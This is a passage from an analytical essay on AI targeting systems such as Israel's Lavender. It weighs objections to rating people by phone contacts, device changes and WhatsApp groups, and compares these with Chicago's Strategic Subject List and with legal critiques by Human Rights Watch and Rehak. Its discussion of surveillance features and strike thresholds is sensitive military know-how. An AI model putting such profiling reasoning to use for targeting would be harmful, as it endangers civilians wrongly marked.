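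Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972, argues that AI supplied the targets the government wanted and the army lacked. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why not 5,000, and the general replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Y.S. had predicted such a shortage. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, but that total does not separate people from buildings or show how many of the targets came from Lavender.

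## Objections to profiling people by association, and the replies

Most critics have written about Lavender, not the book. Human Rights Watch discusses both, but it treats the features in the book as reasons to suspect a person and does not mention that the targets machine looks for launchers. Some objections to rating people also apply to searching for launchers, but others are much weaker there.

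### Links and conduct

A fighter's brother, doctor and landlord may all be in touch with him without helping him fight. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026), a Los Angeles Times report, quotes the criminologist Vasja Badalič as saying of relatives and people who work in propaganda or finance, "they're not combatants, but the machine recognizes them as so". Badalič, who was talking about such systems in general, says this happens because these people communicate in similar ways to fighters. Journalists might be misidentified even more often than relatives, because a reporter who covers Hezbollah may have the numbers of dozens of its members, while a junior fighter may know only his own unit.

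The book's WhatsApp example is even weaker because Hezbollah has a political wing, with 14 lawmakers in Lebanon's parliament (NPR, 2026). A villager may share a WhatsApp group with one of them only to get a road repaired.

In February 2026, for example, Israel killed Ahmad Turmus, 62, in south Lebanon. He was the liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. One of his sons had died fighting for Hezbollah, and the exploding pagers of September 2024 had injured another. His family told Bulos that he was a former fighter who now did administrative work. Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. His links to Hezbollah fit both accounts, so they don't show which is true. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows why it selected him.

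One defence of the method is that investigators have long started with a suspect's associates. Armed groups recruit through family and friends, and their members have to communicate. During the Iraq war, the US military searched phone metadata for suspicious activity, and the National Security Agency built a program called SKYNET to identify al-Qaeda couriers. A courier's job is to connect people, so his pattern of contacts is close to being the conduct itself. For most other people, a link is a reason to find out more. A drone can check a shed that may hide a launcher, but if the link leads to a man like Turmus, an army needs evidence of what he does.

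### Chicago's list

Researchers have measured the effects of a Chicago police program that ranked people partly by their associates. In 2013 the police department began a pilot with a Strategic Subject List of 426 people it considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The ranking used arrests they shared with homicide victims or with people who had been arrested with those victims. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot.

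Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They statistically matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and compared the two groups on five measures related to gun violence. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a shooting or homicide, and the researchers found no effect on the city's homicide trend. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers thought this might be because some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

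The department later produced versions that rated far more people, and ended the programme in 2019. The evaluation mainly tested what police achieved with the list, so it does not prove that the ranking picked the wrong people. But it suggests that officers may use a list for something other than its original purpose. The same danger exists when features meant to help find launchers can also produce a list of people.

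Chicago's police knew who had later been shot, which made an evaluation possible, and a person they wrongly arrested could get a lawyer and be released. An army, by contrast, seldom has such reliable records of who was a fighter, and it cannot reverse a strike. But the law of armed conflict allows it to kill enemy fighters without a trial, which police may not do to gang members.

### Signals that war creates

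Human Rights Watch objects that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, especially in a conflict zone, where people may change numbers or devices in an emergency. The organisation said that virtually all of Gaza's residents had been displaced by September 2024. Two of the book's three small features, changing phones and changing address, therefore described much of the population.

Suppose that in peacetime 30 per cent of fighters and 10 per cent of civilians change phones often. Changing phones often then triples the odds that someone is a fighter. If war raises those figures to 90 and 80 per cent, it should raise the odds by only an eighth. A model that still used the peacetime figures would wrongly triple the odds for the 80 per cent of civilians who now change phones often.

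Engineers could retrain the model on wartime data, but they would need recent, reliable examples of fighters and civilians. B. told Abraham that before the war Israel had not known who the junior fighters were.

Fighters also adapt. NPR reports that Hezbollah largely gave up mobile phones after the pager attack. A feature based on phones might then miss fighters and find the families and office staff who kept their phones. An army could treat the absence of a phone as a feature, but the Carnegie Endowment found that residents of south Lebanon also avoid using their phones when drones are overhead. Turmus switched his phone off the day before he died and left it at home when he went to a municipal meeting.

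This objection applies less to the search for launchers, since displacement does not change what a launcher looks like, but it does apply to clues that connect people to buildings. Several men who spend their nights in a farm building that none of them owns might be a launcher crew, or they might have lost their homes to war.

### Everyone's contacts

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Israel, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says any interference must be necessary and proportionate to its aim. Human Rights Watch says Israel appears to have violated this right in the way it collected and stored data from Gaza. In May 2024 the organisation found that the army had published some of its data, apparently by accident, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data included the surnames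 of the largest extended families in each of the 620 blocks the army had divided Gaza into.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the laws of war may change what counts as arbitrary once fighting begins, so its objection is strongest against collecting data in peacetime. The targets machine would need peacetime collection because Y.S. wants tens of thousands of targets ready before a war. In his introduction, he admits that mass data challenges "our freedom and human rights", but he is referring to data companies and does not apply the point to an army that collects the phone contacts of people in Lebanon.

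Surveillance can also change how people behave towards one another. The Carnegie Endowment reports that people in south Lebanon change the subject if a drone appears while they are discussing politics. They are reacting to drones, not to a rating, but someone who believes that a shared WhatsApp group could get him killed has a good reason to leave it. He may leave even if no system uses that feature.

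An army can reply that it must know what is ordinary to recognise what is unusual. That is true, but a sample may be enough. With a random sample of 10,000 residents, an army could estimate what share of the population changes phones often, to within about one percentage point. It needs everyone's data only if it wants to rate everyone. To find launchers, it could photograph every building and use phone records only near the suspicious ones. This would intrude on fewer people, though it might miss launchers that the photographs do not reveal. Y.S. does not consider this trade-off.

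### The WhatsApp dispute

In April 2024 the software engineer Paul Biggar accused WhatsApp's owner, Meta, of complicity in the killing of people marked by Lavender. According to the news site Middle East Monitor (MEMO), he pointed to the use of shared WhatsApp groups to identify suspects, which the site described as a major factor in Lavender's choices. The Palestinian digital-rights group Sada Social also accused Meta over the use of WhatsApp data. The claim that Lavender used such groups came from Abraham's summary of the book, and none of the officers he quotes said that it did.

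WhatsApp told MEMO that it had "no information that these reports are accurate". It said that it had no backdoors, did not give information in bulk to any government and reviewed each law enforcement request. If true, this answers the charge that Meta handed over everyone's data, but an army might still be able to learn who was in contact with whom without Meta's help.

WhatsApp had already considered that possibility in an internal threat assessment from March 2024, the month before Abraham's Lavender article. The Intercept reported on the assessment in May. Encryption hides what people write, but a government that can monitor enough internet traffic may still work out who is talking to whom. Delaying messages would make such monitoring harder, but it would slow the app for all two billion users. Four people at the company said that many Meta employees learned of the assessment only after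 Abraham's article came out. Asked what WhatsApp had done about the problem, Meta said it had "a proven track record addressing issues we identify".

The assessment is evidence that such monitoring was possible, not that Israel did it or that Lavender used the results. The Intercept's statement that the Israeli military uses WhatsApp activity to mark people is also based on the book, so it does not independently confirm Biggar's claim.

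### A rating nobody can answer

A person on a secret target list cannot see their rating or correct a mistake in it. An Israeli officer telephoned Turmus and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with the people around him. Turmus had no chance to dispute the reason he was targeted. He left the house so that his family would live, and two missiles hit his car less than 30 seconds after he drove off, his relatives told Bulos.

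Outsiders cannot challenge the system on behalf of the person it profiles either. Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply when it published its findings that September. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that, inside the army, Lavender's automation lets operators defer to the system, which limits their opportunities for "meaningful contestation".

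No army shows the enemy its target list, however, and a list compiled by human analysts would be just as secret. The practical question is whether an officer inside the army can object on the person's behalf, as Rabbi Yohanan's study partner did with his 24 reasons. That officer would have to know why the rating is high. Human Rights Watch calls the algorithm's criteria "technically impossible to scrutinize", which is too strong as a claim about all machine learning. A simple spam filter can report how much each feature raised a message's rating. The public does not know whether Lavender gave officers anything similar.

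Even a clear explanation helps only if officers use it. Human Rights Watch cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, in which people kept relying on the output despite contradictory information. This weakens the common defence that a rating merely prompts an inquiry. The defence is sound where the inquiry can lead officers to reject a marked person as a target, and an army could test this by recording how often they do so and why.

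B., who trusted statistics more than a grieving soldier, offered a different defence when he told Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A model does not act out of revenge, which is an advantage over a soldier who has just lost a friend. But an officer who finds killing easier may also be less inclined to look for a mistake. Human Rights Watch uses the term "digital dehumanization" for a related danger, that when a system reduces people to data points, it may become easier to decide to harm them.

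### Fighters, civilians and doubt

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses the usual test for direct participation, which requires that an act be harmful enough, cause the harm directly and be connected to the conflict. Joining a messaging group, buying a phone and moving house do not meet this test.

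The Israeli military replies that it may also attack members of organised armed groups, even when they are not fighting. On this view, a feature is only evidence of membership and need not itself be a hostile act. The reply is sound within limits, but it depends on who counts as a member. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes only people whose continuing role is to fight, while some governments include more people.

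An army must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, cites this rule in objecting to Lavender, while acknowledging that a human makes the final decision to strike. Human Rights Watch argues that rating a whole population creates the opposite presumption.

The rule does not specify what probability of error amounts to doubt. But it applies to each person, and an average can hide large differences between people. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters. If 800 of the 1,000 have high ratings and 776 of those (97 per cent) are fighters, the other 200, rated just above the threshold, include only 124 fighters (62 per cent). The system's precision is 90 per cent, but an officer who picks someone from the lower-rated group has a 38 per cent chance of picking a civilian.

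Human Rights Watch says that attacks violate the laws of war if they harm civilians and are based on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny or further information. The army's own rule similarly requires analysts to verify each target independently, and a 20-second check would not meet either standard.

The same principle protects buildings. An army searching for launchers does not have to decide who belongs to an armed group, but if it suspects that a launcher is hidden in a house, it must still establish that the house is a military target and weigh the expected harm to the people inside.

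### *Automating Civilian Harm*

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock make a broader legal case in *Automating Civilian Harm*, a paper for a June 2026 conference in Montreal on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper covers Lavender and related systems, not the book's plan for finding launchers. Rehak explained the argument in a May 2026 talk, which the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data-protection association, summarises in its *Bericht* (2026).

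Rehak treats the rating, the threshold, the tracking of men to their homes, the choice of bomb and the permitted number of civilian deaths as parts of one procedure. He and Woodcock compare this procedure with the legal duties to distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions to protect civilians, and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. Rehak also draws on data-protection principles, such as using data only for a stated purpose and collecting no more than necessary.

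Rehak questions who counts as an enemy, since "Hamas" can come to include office workers and people whose contacts and movements resemble a fighter's. He also objects to the changing threshold. If officers lower it on days when the system finds nobody, the number of strikes depends on a quota rather than on the danger people pose. He considers such a system a mass violation of the law. He also sees a contradiction in the choice of weapons, because the army permitted fewer civilian deaths for a junior target than for a senior one, yet used cheaper and less precise bombs against junior targets.

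He argues that errors are part of how such a system works. In his view, an army that produces thousands of targets with a known error rate cannot dismiss the wrong ones as isolated mistakes or call the killings "targeted". He compares the system to a "dumb bomb" whose apparent precision exists only in the data, and he calls this statistical method of killing a war crime. He holds politicians, commanders and the companies involved responsible, and thinks debates about whether a person or a machine decided distract from their responsibility.

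Rehak's strongest point is about the threshold. When officers lower it to fill a list, more people become targets even though the army has learned nothing new about them. The argument from errors is less conclusive, because human analysts also make mistakes and the law requires feasible checks rather than certainty. But a known error rate makes it harder to excuse skipping those checks.

Rehak (2026) goes further in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, a summary of another talk, and says that the actual goal of such systems is to harm civilians. The officers' testimony about Lavender supports a different charge, that the army accepted large numbers of civilian deaths to kill junior militants. Intelligence analysts gave more direct evidence of an intention to affect civilians when they described "power targets", civilian buildings that The Gospel reportedly identified. Human Rights Watch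 cites their explanation that destroying these buildings was meant to create a shock and lead civilians to pressure Hamas.

Others also blame the procedure but would keep the technology. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 157 people in February 2026. An article in Lawfare argued that the problem was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it, and that the US military already had the tools to use AI responsibly. In Berliner Gazette's *The Myth of ‘Targeted Killing’*, Rehak's professional association and two other groups say they want "targeted killing" with systems like Lavender outlawed as a war crime.

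AI might also help an army avoid harming civilians. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by the American research organisation CNA, draws on more than 2,000 real cases of civilian harm. It identifies 12 ways in which the harm came about and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. This is an estimate of AI's potential, and the paper does not measure lives saved. Also, software that warns a pilot about a family in a building does not need to rate anyone as a militant.
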